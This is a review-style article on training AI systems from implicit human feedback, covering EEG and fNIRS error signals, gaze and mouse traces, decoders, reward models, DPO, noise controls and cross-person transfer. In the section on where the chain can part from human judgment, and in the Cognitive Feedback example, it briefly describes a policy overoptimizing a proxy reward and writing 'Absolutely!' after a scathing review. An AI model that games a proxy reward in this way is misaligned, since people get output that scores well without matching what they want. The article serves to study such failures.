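# Learned decoders and reward models between human judgment and a trained policy

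## From a human reaction to a training reward

Most methods for training an AI system on human feedback ask people to give it deliberately, by pressing a button, picking the better of two answers or typing a rating. A smaller line of research records how people react while they watch or use the system, and trains on those reactions. The recording may capture electrical activity in the brain, blood flow, eye movements, facial expressions or the next message in a chat. A machine has to interpret the recording before it can be used for training, and any misinterpretation carries over into the training.

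In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (Xu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020), a person wearing an electrode cap watches a computer-controlled agent cross a ten-by-ten maze toward a fixed target. The agent moves every 1.5 seconds. When it heads the wrong way, the person notices, and their brain responds within a fraction of a second. The cap records this response in the electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of electrical activity at the scalp. A trained model, the decoder, scores the recording to detect probable errors. When it detects one, the training program subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward for that move, so the agent makes the move less often over many games.

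The human judgment is what the person thinks of the move. The raw signal is what the equipment records, in this case the EEG. The decoder turns the raw signal into a label, a score or a probability. This output becomes a decoded label once the training program treats it as if the person had given it. The policy is the model being trained, the rule the agent uses to pick its moves. The chain is the whole sequence from judgment to policy.

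### The raw signals

The brain response in the maze example is an error-related potential, or ErrP. It appears in the EEG when a person makes an error or sees one, and *Error-related potentials during continuous feedback* treats the name as an umbrella term for several components. Poole and Lee's (2021) survey, *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, places a negative peak 80 to 300 milliseconds after the event and a positive peak 200 to 500 milliseconds after it. The peaks stand out in an average over many trials (185 in the survey's example) but are hard to see in a single trial, because the electrodes also pick up the brain's other activity.

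A training program needs a separate answer for each move rather than an average across moves. *Errare machinale est* (Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán, 2014) reviewed more than a decade of work and found consistent evidence that decoders can detect ErrPs in single trials. For each move, the maze decoder takes an 800-millisecond slice of EEG, filters out noise, relates it to the average responses to correct and wrong moves, and computes a score. A score above a set threshold counts as an ErrP.

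Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) measures a slower signal. A headband shines infrared light into the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, and the returning light shows changes in blood flow. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (Santaniello, Russell and colleagues, 2025) gives a lag of 5 to 7 seconds, during which the maze agent would have made three or four more moves. A decoder could therefore hardly match a reading to a single move, though it might capture how a whole stretch of play is going. fNIRS does tolerate body movement better than EEG and locates activity more precisely. Santaniello and colleagues recorded 25 people who watched or steered a simulated robot arm, a lunar lander and the game Flappy Bird. They trained decoders to tell good play from bad, but did not train an agent on the output.

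Other raw signals can be recorded without touching the head. Gaze shows which words a reader dwells on, and *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (2026) adds it to the text as an input for predicting which answer people will prefer. A classifier can sort facial expressions into positive and negative feedback, as in *DQN-TAMER* (2018), or a model can map them to reward values, as in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020). For chat replies, *UPSHIFT* (2026) assumes that users who revise an answer are, on average, steering it toward one they would like better.

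### Why train on reactions

The most obvious motive is to reduce labeling effort. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure that only 1 to 3 percent of users press thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a chat model's answers. Nearly everyone who reads a long answer, however, has to scroll through it. Poole and Lee note that a person whose ErrPs are used as feedback still has to pay attention, so *Hybrid brain-computer interface using error-related potential and reinforcement learning* slightly overstates the case when it describes ErrPs as feedback with no extra mental load.

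Another attraction of brain signals is speed. Xu and colleagues asked online workers to label the maze agent's moves by key press. Even after the researchers dropped trials with few responses, the workers caught 53 percent of wrong moves when the agent moved every 1.5 seconds and 22 percent when it moved every half second. The ErrP decoder caught more at the slower pace, but it was tested with different people in a laboratory, so the comparison doesn't show which method works better for the same person. Poole and Lee call the research inconclusive on whether brain signals give faster and steadier feedback.

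For people who cannot speak or move, a brain signal may be the only way to communicate. *Feel Your Reach* reports a test of eight people with spinal cord injuries. Their ErrPs were weaker on average and more varied than those of eight controls, but participants in both groups who had a clear ErrP still gave results above chance. Usama, Niazi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Trial Classification of Error-Related Potentials in People with Motor Disabilities*, looked for ErrPs in 43 people with cerebral palsy, amputations or strokes. The most severely disabled people may be the hardest to help. In *The challenge of controlling an auditory BCI*, five of seven such patients could not control a brain interface that relied on sounds. That interface did not use ErrPs, so the result is evidence about the difficulty of working with these patients more than about ErrPs.

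Poole and Lee call feedback from biological signals intrinsic, to distinguish it from explicit feedback such as a button press and implicit feedback such as a smile. Early systems used it to correct machines' mistakes rather than to train them. Schmidt, Blankertz and Treder (2012), in *Online detection of error-related potentials boosts the performance of mental typewriters*, used error-related potentials (ErrPs) to veto mistakes by a brain-controlled speller, an idea then more than a decade old, and raised spelling speed by 49 percent on average. Brain-interface researchers also tried ErrPs as rewards in toy tasks, mostly without reference to the parallel work on learning from human feedback. Later groups adapted methods from that work or, like Xu and colleagues, designed new ones to tolerate decoding errors. The field is still small. Xavier Fidêncio, Klaes and Iossifidis (2022), in *Error-Related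 Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces*, found fewer studies aimed at learning than at correction. A 2026 mini-review of robots that work with people, *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration*, found 13 studies, all from laboratories.

### Measuring a decoder

Suppose the maze agent makes 1,000 moves, 200 of them wrong. Across twelve people, Xu and colleagues' decoder correctly classified an average of 73 percent of wrong moves and 70 percent of correct ones. Those rates would give the following counts.

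| | Decoder reports an error | Decoder reports no error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong moves | 146 | 54 | 200 |
| Correct moves | 240 | 560 | 800 |
| All moves | 386 | 614 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity, the share of real errors that the decoder flags, is 0.73 (146 of 200). Specificity, the share of correct moves that it leaves unflagged, is 0.70 (560 of 800). Accuracy, the share of all moves that it gets right, is 0.71 (706 of 1,000).

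Accuracy is misleading when errors are rare. A decoder that never flagged a move as wrong would be right on 800 moves, an accuracy of 0.80, but the agent would learn nothing from it. Chance level, the score that guessing would reach, therefore depends on the mix of cases. For accuracy, it is 0.5 when wrong and correct moves are equally common, but 0.8 here if the guess is always "correct."

F1 does not count the correct moves that the decoder leaves unflagged. It is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision, where precision is the share of flags that mark real errors. Precision in the example is 146 of 386, or 0.38, which brings F1 to 0.50. Most penalties would go to correct moves, even though the decoder is right about seven moves in ten. The agent could still learn over many repetitions, because a wrong move draws a penalty 73 percent of the time and a correct one 30 percent.

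All of these numbers depend on the threshold. A lower threshold catches more errors but raises more false alarms. The AUC, the area under the curve of sensitivity against false-alarm rate, does not depend on any one threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong move scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The maze decoder reached an AUC of 0.89 in a test with five people, and Schmidt and colleagues' speller reached 0.90.

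### Rewards and reward models

In reinforcement learning an agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. At each step it is in a state $s$ (a square of the maze), takes an action $a$ (one of four moves) and receives a reward $R$. The policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return $G_t$, the total of all rewards still to come after step $t$, in which each further step of delay shrinks a reward by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

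$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma\, G_{t+1}.$$ The maze itself pays out only at the end, for a win or a loss, and the agent needs many games to work out which moves mattered. A penalty right after a wrong move shortens the search.

Nobody can watch every move of a long training run, though. A reward model is a trained model that predicts a reward for behavior, including behavior that nobody has judged. Christiano and colleagues, in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), fitted one to comparisons: people watched pairs of short clips and said which they preferred. The Bradley–Terry formula links such choices to rewards. If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the rewards of two options, the probability that a person prefers $A$ is

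$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two options with equal rewards each have a 50 percent chance of being chosen, while a lead of 1 gives the higher-reward option a 73 percent chance and a lead of 2 gives it 88 percent. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the formula by assuming that a person perceives each option's reward plus random noise and picks the larger sum. Training fits the rewards to make the recorded choices as likely as possible, by minimizing $-\log \sigma(r(\text{preferred}) - r(\text{rejected}))$ over all pairs. Only the difference between the two rewards matters, so adding the same constant to both changes nothing.

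Developers of language models use the same idea in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025) outlines the process in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers train a model to follow instructions, fit a reward model to people's preferences, and then optimize the language model against the reward model's scores. These scores are a proxy, a measurable quantity that training optimizes in place of the human judgment it stands for.

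Ordinary RLHF thus has one learned model between the human label and the policy. With brain signals, the person gives no label, so a second learned model, the decoder, has to produce one. The reward model's training data then does not distinguish the decoder's mistakes from the person's opinions. The noise in the Bradley–Terry formula does not cover these mistakes either, because it makes errors common when the preference is close and rare when it is clear, while a decoder can also misread a clear preference.

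### Three layouts

The simplest way to connect a decoder to a policy is to use its output directly as reward. In the maze, a detected ErrP adds a penalty to the maze's own reward. In other work, the decoded signal replaces the task's reward. Poole and Lee describe a simulated robot arm that learned to pick the middle one of five objects. The arm received +1 when the decoder found no ErrP, and when the decoder found one, the arm received −0.5 or −1, depending on the severity of the error. This scheme treats the absence of an ErrP as approval, but it can also mean no feedback, so the designer has to choose between the two interpretations. Using the output directly as reward also requires the person to watch throughout, which meant about 2,000 moves per volunteer in the maze.

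A reward model can replace the person watching the policy. The person reacts to a sample of behavior, the decoder uses that reaction to label the sample, and the labels train a reward model that scores the policy's later behavior. Xu and colleagues also did this, fitting an auxiliary reward to decoded labels from 10 or 20 recorded games. Luo and colleagues, whose work Poole and Lee describe, used preferences instead. A volunteer watched two clips and silently chose one. The interface then picked a clip at random, and an ErrP meant that it had picked the clip the volunteer had not chosen. The decoder was right 67 percent of the time on average, and its output went into a reward model like Christiano's.

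Decoded preferences can also train a policy with no separate reward model, through direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced. RLHF usually maximizes reward minus a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for straying from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For the policy that solves this problem exactly, the reward of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is

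$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The term $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible answers and far too costly to compute. But two answers to the same prompt share it, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry difference. What remains is a loss on the policy alone, with $y_w$ the preferred and $y_l$ the rejected answer:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right).$$

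Minimizing it makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The policy's own probabilities hold the reward implicitly.

Chang and colleagues applied this to reading behavior. They recorded the mouse movements and webcam gaze of 59 online workers who judged chat models' answers, and trained a decoder to predict which of two answers a worker preferred. The decoder was 55 percent accurate with text alone and 64 percent accurate with the recorded signals added, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. Chang and colleagues call this decoder a reward model, but it cannot score an answer that nobody has read, because it needs a reader's mouse and gaze traces as input. They then used the decoded preferences to train eight small language models with a variant of DPO that takes the decoder's confidence into account. The largest gain from this training, as scored by another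 language model, came from a decoder that used the mouse without gaze, although adding gaze had made the decoder more accurate.

Some systems decode preferences without using them for training. *Learning User Preferences for Trajectories from Brain Signals* (2019) uses EEG to identify which robot movement a person wants, with results comparable to button presses. *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (2026) uses decoded satisfaction to refine a chat model's answers in real time.

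### Where the chain can part from human judgment

A wrong penalty in the maze can start at any link. The person may be mistaken about the best route or may have looked away. The signal may reflect something other than the person's judgment. According to *A deep neural network and transfer learning combined method for cross-task classification*, ErrPs occur after unexpected events as well as perceived errors, so a clever move that surprises the watcher could register as a mistake. The decoder may misclassify the signal, particularly if it was not trained on that person's data or if the relation between signal and judgment has changed since training, which is called drift. The rule that turns the decoder's output into a reward may set the penalty too high or count silence as praise. A reward model may spread the error from a few wrong labels to squares that nobody watched. A policy that trains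 for long enough may also overoptimize, scoring better on the proxy while people would judge its behavior worse.

A mismatch between decoded and stated preferences does not show which is wrong. *Modeling User Preferences via Brain-Computer Interfacing* (2024) reports that the two do not always agree and takes this as a reason to question what people say explicitly, but a decoder that misread its signal would produce the same disagreement.

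## What the decoder learns to detect

A decoder learns to reproduce the labels in its training data, so an accurate decoder recovers human judgment from the signal only if those labels record what each person thought. Otherwise, it recovers whatever the labels do record. Its accuracy score cannot show the difference, because the test labels come from the same source as the training labels.

In the maze experiment, the researchers knew where the target was, so a program, rather than the people wearing the cap, labelled each move right or wrong. The decoder learned to tell apart the brain responses that followed right and wrong moves. The source of the labels hardly matters when the target is visible, since almost everyone agrees which way is wrong, but it matters a good deal for film reviews, pictures or chat answers, where people disagree.

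### Where the labels come from

A coded rule is the easiest way to get labels. In the fNIRS study of robot arms and simple games, Santaniello and colleagues compared each action with a set of near-optimal actions and graded the agent's play as optimal, sub-optimal or poor. Their decoders reached an average F1 of 67 percent with two grades and 46 percent with more than two. Such a rule labels every step consistently, but the labels contain no information about taste. A later fNIRS robot study, *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (2026), acknowledges that labels of this kind may not match the participant's own judgment.

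Rule-based labels also penalize a decoder for reading people correctly. Suppose a watcher wrongly believes that a good move is a mistake, and the EEG shows a clear ErrP. The rule marks the move as correct, so training treats the decoder's accurate reading as a false alarm. If a program can already grade the behavior, it could also supply the reward without a brain signal. The decoder is useful in tasks that have no such rule, where its users have to assume that people respond to unwanted behavior much as they respond to a wrong turn in a maze.

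Other studies derive the label from whether a physiological measurement passes a threshold. *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026), a driving study, uses the occurrence of a brain response as its label, and other systems treat strong alpha waves in the EEG as a sign of relaxation. Such a label is specific to one person at one moment and can be collected without interrupting them, but it does not show what the response was about. A decoder could predict threshold crossings almost perfectly and still provide no information about approval, because the prediction and the label both describe the same physiology. Connecting that physiology to approval eventually requires asking people what they think.

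*EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* tested whether decoders could identify from EEG recordings whether a person was satisfied with a computer-generated image. Ten people each looked at 130 images, with the prompt that had produced each one, and rated them satisfactory or unsatisfactory. They rated each image again straight afterwards, and the researchers dropped the trials in which the two ratings differed. The best decoder, a model pretrained on other EEG recordings, identified the rating correctly 80.7 percent of the time on a balanced set, where guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

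Labels from a person's own report can capture disagreement between people, which a rule cannot. But dropping inconsistent ratings removes the borderline cases, so accuracy would probably be lower in ordinary use. The researchers intend the system for people who cannot press a button, but those people cannot easily supply the training labels. Pressing a button also produces brain activity, which a decoder might detect instead of the opinion. The researchers guarded against this by ending the recording window 0.3 seconds before the press. With that window, removing the electrodes over the brain's movement areas reduced accuracy less than removing those over any other region, while removing the frontal electrodes lowered accuracy to 75.9 percent. Both results suggest that the decoder was detecting more than preparation to move the hand.

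### When the decoder also receives the text

EEG is a weak signal, so many decoders for text and images also receive the item being judged as a second input. This input makes the decoder more accurate, but it can also make the person's EEG unnecessary. A language model can often classify a review as positive from its words alone, regardless of the reader's brain activity.

Information theory separates the two contributions. Let $Y$ be the label, $X$ the text and $E$ the EEG, and let $I$ measure how much one quantity reveals about another. Then

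$$I(Y; X, E) = I(Y; X) + I(Y; E \mid X).$$

$I(Y;X)$ is the information the text provides about the label, and $I(Y; E \mid X)$ is the information the EEG adds once the decoder has the text. A decoder can be highly accurate even when the EEG adds nothing and the second term is zero. A policy trained on its output would then be learning from a language model's predictions based on the text.

The source of the labels limits how large the second term can be. If a sentence has the same label for every reader, the text alone determines the label and the term is exactly zero. EEG can still raise a real decoder's accuracy, but only by making up for information the decoder failed to extract from the text. If the labels are people's own reports, two readers may disagree about the same sentence, and no text model can be right about both without knowing something about the reader. EEG might supply that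 information.

### Cognitive Feedback

Harada and Oseki (2025), in *Cognitive Feedback*, ran the whole chain from EEG to a trained language model. They used recordings from ZuCo, a public corpus of EEG and eye movements, in which twelve people read 400 sentences from film reviews. The sentences already had sentiment labels from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, with 140 labeled positive, 137 neutral and 123 negative. They turned these labels into preferences by pairing positive sentences with neutral or negative ones and counting the positive sentence as preferred.

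The readers judged the sentiment of one sentence at a time. They did not compare sentences or say which they liked, so a reader who judged a gushing review positive but found it ridiculous would still count as preferring it.

Harada and Oseki built the decoder from Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta, by replacing its word-predicting output with a single score. The decoder received the text and, for each word, 840 numbers summarizing the EEG recorded while the reader's eyes rested on that word. They trained it with the Bradley–Terry loss on nine tenths of the sentences and tested it on the remaining tenth, repeating this until every tenth had served as the test. They also ran the decoder with no EEG and with random numbers in place of the EEG.

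| Decoder | Text alone | Text and EEG | Text and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 79.3% | 82.9% | 75.4% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 79.1% | 81.6% | 77.4% |

With Llama-3-8B, EEG added 3.6 percentage points, or about 130 of the 3,640 test pairs. The pairs overlap heavily, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent pairs would. Each tenth of the data has about 14 positive sentences and 26 others, which make 364 pairs, so changing the score of one positive sentence can change the outcome of up to 26 pairs. However, Harada and Oseki report that the gain is statistically significant, and there is a smaller gain with the second model.

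The label belongs to the sentence rather than the reader, so the 3.6-point gain measures what EEG contributed where Llama's judgment of the text was wrong. A better text model might close that gap without any readers. The number of test pairs also matches one verdict per pair of sentences, rather than one per reader. The experiment therefore does not show whether the decoder could distinguish a reader who liked a sentence from one who did not.

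It is also unclear what in the EEG helped. In *EEGHyena2*, Zhou and Liu (2026) used the same kind of 840-number summaries, from 30 ZuCo readers, to try to tell content words such as nouns and verbs from function words such as "the" and "in." They reached an AUC of 0.53 from a single word's EEG, barely above chance, while four simple eye-movement measures reached 0.64. The EEG summaries had 90.5 percent balanced accuracy in identifying which of the 30 people was reading.

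ZuCo also has no word-level EEG for words that a reader skipped, so the gaps in the data show where the reader looked. Readers skipped 46 percent of function words but only 13 percent of content words. Some of the 3.6 points could therefore come from reading behavior, which a webcam or eye tracker might capture without an EEG cap. Harada and Oseki did not test eye movements in place of EEG, or EEG without text. However, Zhou and Liu did not test sentiment, and their AUC rose to 0.80 when they averaged 64 words of the same class, so a faint signal could add up over a sentence.

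Harada and Oseki then used direct preference optimization on the decoded preferences to train GPT-2-large, a 774-million-parameter language model, to write positive film reviews. For comparison, they trained one policy on human sentiment ratings and another on the text-only decoder's output, which they call AI feedback. Only 47 sentences had human ratings, so they trained all three policies on only the 506 pairs formed from those sentences. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged which of two outputs was more positive, and they averaged the results over two types of prompt and five trials.

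The policy trained on EEG-based labels wrote more positive text than the untrained model and did about as well as the other two policies, or slightly better. With so little data, this is weak evidence that the three kinds of feedback are equally good. If the decoders' accuracies carried over to these 506 pairs, adding EEG would have corrected a net of only about 18 labels, too few to make much difference to a policy. The comparison also lacks a policy trained on labels from the noise decoder. That decoder was right on three pairs in four, so its labels might well have trained GPT-2 to write positive reviews too.

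The score measures only positivity. In one example, the trained policy received the opening of a scathing review, in which the reviewer asked whether anyone really needed a 77-minute film, and continued it with "Absolutely!" Training on more pairs made the output more positive, even after negative openings. The policy learned the goal it was assigned, but no reader had expressed a wish for more positive text.

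The experiment doesn't show that the decoder reduces labeling work either. In each test, the decoder trained on labels for nine tenths of the sentences and predicted labels for the remaining tenth. To reduce the work, a decoder trained on a small labeled set would have to work on a much larger unlabeled one, which Harada and Oseki propose as future work.

### Better than noise, no better than nothing

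*VLFEEDBACK-EEG*, a 2026 dataset, comes closer to measuring preferences. Twenty-one people compared pairs of answers from models that handle both images and text while researchers recorded their EEG. The EEG carried some information about preferences, and more about human labels than about AI-generated ones, as we would expect if the signal reflects the person as well as the item.

But combining the EEG with pretrained reward models did not beat the reward models alone, although real EEG consistently beat noise. These findings are compatible because the first compares EEG with no EEG, while the second compares it with noise.

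Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Aligned Value Learning for Selective Adoption of EEG Fusion in Human-Robot Collaboration*, measured both. They used three public datasets in which people worked with or watched robots. On each they compared a predictor without EEG, a fused predictor with the matching EEG, and the same fused predictor with EEG shuffled among the cases. For a predicted probability $p$ and an outcome $y$ of 0 or 1, they scored each prediction by its Brier loss, $L = (p-y)^2$. They then defined two gains for each case:

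$$G_{\text{system}} = L_{\text{without EEG}} - L_{\text{matched EEG}}, \qquad G_{\text{matching}} = L_{\text{shuffled EEG}} - L_{\text{matched EEG}}.$$

System gain is the improvement from adding EEG to the predictor. Matching gain is the improvement from using each case's own EEG instead of EEG from another case, averaged over several shuffles. The table gives the AUC for each version.

| What the predictor had to identify | Without EEG | Matched EEG | Shuffled EEG |
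|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a robot had picked the wrong target | 0.718 | 0.830 | 0.670 |
| Whether an observed robot action was an error | 0.493 | 0.769 | 0.502 |
| Whether the human or the robot would act next | 0.859 | 0.867 | 0.844 |

EEG plainly helped with robot errors. In the dataset of observed actions, the predictor without EEG was at chance, so all the useful information came from the brain signal. EEG barely helped predict who would act next. The average matching gain, which compares the right EEG with the wrong EEG, was 0.0106 (95 percent confidence interval 0.0084 to 0.0128), because the fused predictor had come to depend on its EEG input and the wrong EEG made it worse. The average system gain, which compares the right EEG with no EEG, was 0.0006 (interval −0.0027 to 0.0035).

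The same reasoning applies to the film reviews. When noise replaced the EEG, the decoder's score fell to 75.4 percent, which Harada and Oseki reasonably take as a sign that real EEG contains relevant information. The decoder did 7.5 points better with EEG than with noise, and one could argue that this is the fairer comparison, because noise gives the decoder an equal number of extra inputs. But anyone building a chain can leave the EEG out, and the decoder did 3.6 points better with EEG than without it.

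EEG can help in some cases even if it adds little on average. Yu and colleagues trained another model to predict when the fused predictor would do better, and used the fused predictor for only the most promising 40 percent of cases. This raised the average gain from 0.0006 to 0.0020 in the task of predicting who would act next. The gain is still small compared with the original loss of 0.1422, but it suggests that a decoder could use EEG selectively.

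### Noise controls in EEG-to-text research

Researchers who try to turn EEG into text have argued longest about side inputs. Their systems usually join an EEG encoder to a pretrained language model, which can produce fluent sentences without any information from the EEG.

Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, tested such systems on ZuCo, the corpus that Harada and Oseki later used. They trained and tested each model on either EEG or random numbers, in all four combinations. They also ran every test with and without teacher forcing, which supplies the model with the correct previous words at each step. Teacher forcing is normal in training, but in testing it gives the model most of the sentence it is supposed to decode.

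The scores below are for BART, one of three language models tested. BLEU-1 is roughly the percentage of words in the output that also occur in the true sentence.

| Training and test input | BLEU-1 with teacher forcing | BLEU-1 without it |
|---|---|---|
| EEG, then EEG | 39.3 | 13.7 |
| EEG, then noise | 39.3 | 13.9 |
| Noise, then EEG | 39.7 | 14.1 |
| Noise, then noise | 39.7 | 14.2 |

Teacher forcing nearly tripled the score, and the EEG made no visible difference. Without teacher forcing, the models often began their output with "He was..." regardless of what the person had been reading. A sentence about a mediocre film was decoded as a claim that someone had won a seat in Congress. Without teacher forcing, only T5, of the three language models, did better on both sets of reading tasks when trained and tested on EEG rather than noise, by 1.1 points on one set and half a point on the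 other. Pegasus did 1.5 points better on one set and 0.6 points worse on the other.

These results show that a chain can produce respectable scores without using the brain signal, and that its designers may not notice until they remove that signal. They don't refute *Cognitive Feedback*, because writing out a sentence is much harder than choosing the more positive of two, and Harada and Oseki's decoder did worse with noise.

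Later work has tried to build systems that pass the test. *Escaping the BLEU Trap* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained models on real EEG and then fed them noise. One of the older systems gave identical results either way. GLIM, a more recent one, still wrote fluent sentences from noise. The paper's own system produced gibberish, as it should if it depends on its input. With real EEG, its output identified the right sentence among 24 candidates 16.2 percent of the time, against 4.2 percent for guessing. But it recovered only 2.7 percent of the meaningful words, while the older system that ignored the EEG recovered 2.0 percent by repeating common ones.

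Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, blame the data more than the models. On ZuCo, they could not statistically distinguish eight models' scores on EEG from their scores on noise. They therefore recorded a new corpus over eight days, in which people silently recalled the same sentences 4 or 16 times. They scored how well vectors computed from the EEG correlated with vectors computed from the text. One older system reached 14.9 percent with EEG and 6.0 percent with noise, and the other seven models showed similar gaps.

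This is the best evidence so far that such models can use EEG, but the noise baseline needs checking. For all eight models, the noise scores on the new corpus match those on ZuCo to two decimal places, which is hard to explain if the scores came from separate measurements on different sentences. Each sentence also recurs across sessions, so a model tested on a held-out session may have already seen the test sentences in training.

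### Real signals that carry the wrong information

A decoder can pass a noise test and still use the wrong part of the signal. EEG changes slowly as people tire and electrodes dry, so recordings made a few minutes apart resemble each other whatever the person is thinking. *Training on the test set?* (2018) reanalyzed a well-known EEG study that had presented each class of stimulus in its own block of time. Accuracy dropped to chance when the reanalysis kept whole blocks out of the training data. It was nearly perfect with labels that varied only by block and had nothing to do with the stimuli.

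How much this inflates results is in dispute. A reply, *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (2020), reports an inflation of less than 10 percent in its own version of the test, compared with the critics' figure of about 50 percent. Even a 10 percent inflation would be much larger than a gain of 3.6 points.

Feedback studies have the same problem when good and bad behavior come in separate stretches. If an agent plays well for five minutes and then badly for five, a decoder can score highly by distinguishing early recordings from late ones. In Wang and colleagues' system, one component distinguished film reviews from biographies with 83.5 percent accuracy, but participants in the ZuCo dataset read the two in separate tasks, so differences between the recordings may account for part of that accuracy. Random noise would not expose this shortcut,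 because it contains no trace of when a recording was made. A decoder that relied on timing would fail on noise, just as one that detected the intended signal would.

Shuffling real signals within a block tests whether the decoder uses the response to each item. The shuffled recordings keep the marks of the person, the equipment and the time of day, but no longer match particular items. If accuracy stays high, the decoder was not using the response to the item. Yu and colleagues shuffled within each person and each stage of the experiment for their matching gain.

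### Rerunning the chain without the person

Researchers can apply the same control to the whole chain. They keep the behavior, the labels and the amount of data the same, but pair each item with a signal recorded for a different one. They then retrain the decoder, decode new labels, refit the reward model if there is one, and train a new policy with unchanged settings. In a second rerun, they leave the signal out. If the policies from these reruns do as well as the original policy, the original's success came from the text, the task's own reward or more training.

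Random noise that replaces the brain signal should resemble it. *Unlocking Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2025) uses noise with the same scale and variance as the brain data, since a model might fail on other noise merely because the numbers are too large or too small. It also matters whether the decoder is retrained on the noise, because retraining shows how well a decoder can perform without brain data. Testing a decoder on noise after training it on real EEG shows how much it relies on the EEG.

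These reruns also establish the chance level. On one part of a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about EEG recordings, *EEGJev* (2026) tested guessing based on how common each answer was, a model that received only the question text, and shuffled EEG. All three scored between 43.5 and 43.8 percent. A system that scored 45 percent there would have learned almost nothing from the EEG, even though uniform guessing among four options would score only 25 percent.

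The number of people matters more here than the number of items, because one person's recordings have a lot in common. *RAG-based EEG-to-Text Translation Using Deep Learning and LLMs* (2026) averages each person's scores for real and for shuffled EEG, so fifty sentences from one reader count as one observation, and then tests whether real EEG scores better across people.

A decoder with no side input still needs the control if the policy it trains has another source of reward. The maze agent, for example, would learn something from the maze's own reward alone. The decoder in the earlier example penalized 386 moves in 1,000, so a suitable comparison is an agent that receives the same number of penalties on randomly chosen moves.

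The image study lacks such a rerun, so it is hard to tell how much the EEG contributed to its results. In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, when the decoder classified a viewer's EEG as "unsatisfied," a language model criticized the image and rewrote the prompt, and the system then drew a new image. With GPT-4o's image generator, the share of images that people found satisfactory rose from 65 percent for the first attempt to 92 percent at the end. The researchers argue that the steady improvement over five rounds rules out mere random restarts. But the language model saw both the original request and the flawed image, so it could notice errors such as a wrong number of coins without the EEG. The main comparison is with the first image, which doesn't separate the effect of the EEG from that of the rewrites. Repeating the loop with EEG from other trials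 and the same number of rewrites would show how much of the 27-point gain came from the viewers' EEG.

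## Decoding people the decoder was not trained on

A decoder that correctly interprets one person's signal can still fail on another's. If it works only on people who have supplied labeled recordings, each new person needs a calibration session, in which their signal is recorded with known labels, before their reactions can be used. A decoder that worked on anyone wearing the cap would let a developer collect reactions from thousands of people without these sessions.

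### Why people's signals differ

The skull and scalp weaken and blur the brain's electrical activity before it reaches the electrodes. The folds of the cortex differ between people and affect which electrodes pick up a given response. Many decoders therefore start with spatial filters, weighted sums of the electrodes that bring out one source of activity and suppress others. *A Plug&Play P300 BCI Using Information Geometry* (2014) calls these filters very specific to the person. Slight differences in cap placement between people also change the sums.

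The timing of the ErrP also varies between people. A decoder trained on someone whose positive peak comes 250 milliseconds after the error will give most weight to that moment, and will partly miss the response of someone whose peak comes at 400 milliseconds.

Attention changes the size of the response. According to *Error-related Potential Variability* (2023), the positive peak grows as people become more consciously aware of the error, so someone whose mind has wandered may show little response even to an obvious mistake. People can also follow the same instruction in different ways. One person judging a robot arm may react as soon as it turns the wrong way, while another waits to see where the block lands, so the decoder would need a different time window for each.

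### Four ways to train and test a decoder

Studies report four kinds of score, which answer different questions.

| Method | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Within-person | One person's recordings | Other recordings from that person |
| Pooled | Several people's recordings | Other recordings from the same people |
| Leave-one-subject-out | Recordings from everyone but one person | Recordings from the person left out |
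| Fine-tuned | Several people's recordings, then a few from a new person | The rest of the new person's recordings |

Only the leave-one-subject-out test shows how well a decoder would work on a person it was not trained on. A pooled score is not evidence of this kind of transfer, even though one decoder handles many people, because the decoder has already trained on data from all of them.

### Transfer in the fNIRS experiment

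Santaniello and colleagues reported all four kinds of score for their fNIRS recordings of robot and game play. They recruited 25 volunteers aged 19 to 27 and excluded two from the analysis. There were three tasks, each with a watching and a steering version, and each person completed three or four of the six conditions. Each condition lasted two to five minutes and had at least 10 participants.

In the watching conditions, a computer-controlled agent began each episode by playing well, but it could switch to poor play for the rest of the episode. The robot arm, for example, might move smoothly to the wrong place (sub-optimal play) or jerk about and drop the block (the worst grade). The decoders had to distinguish either good play from poor play or all three grades.

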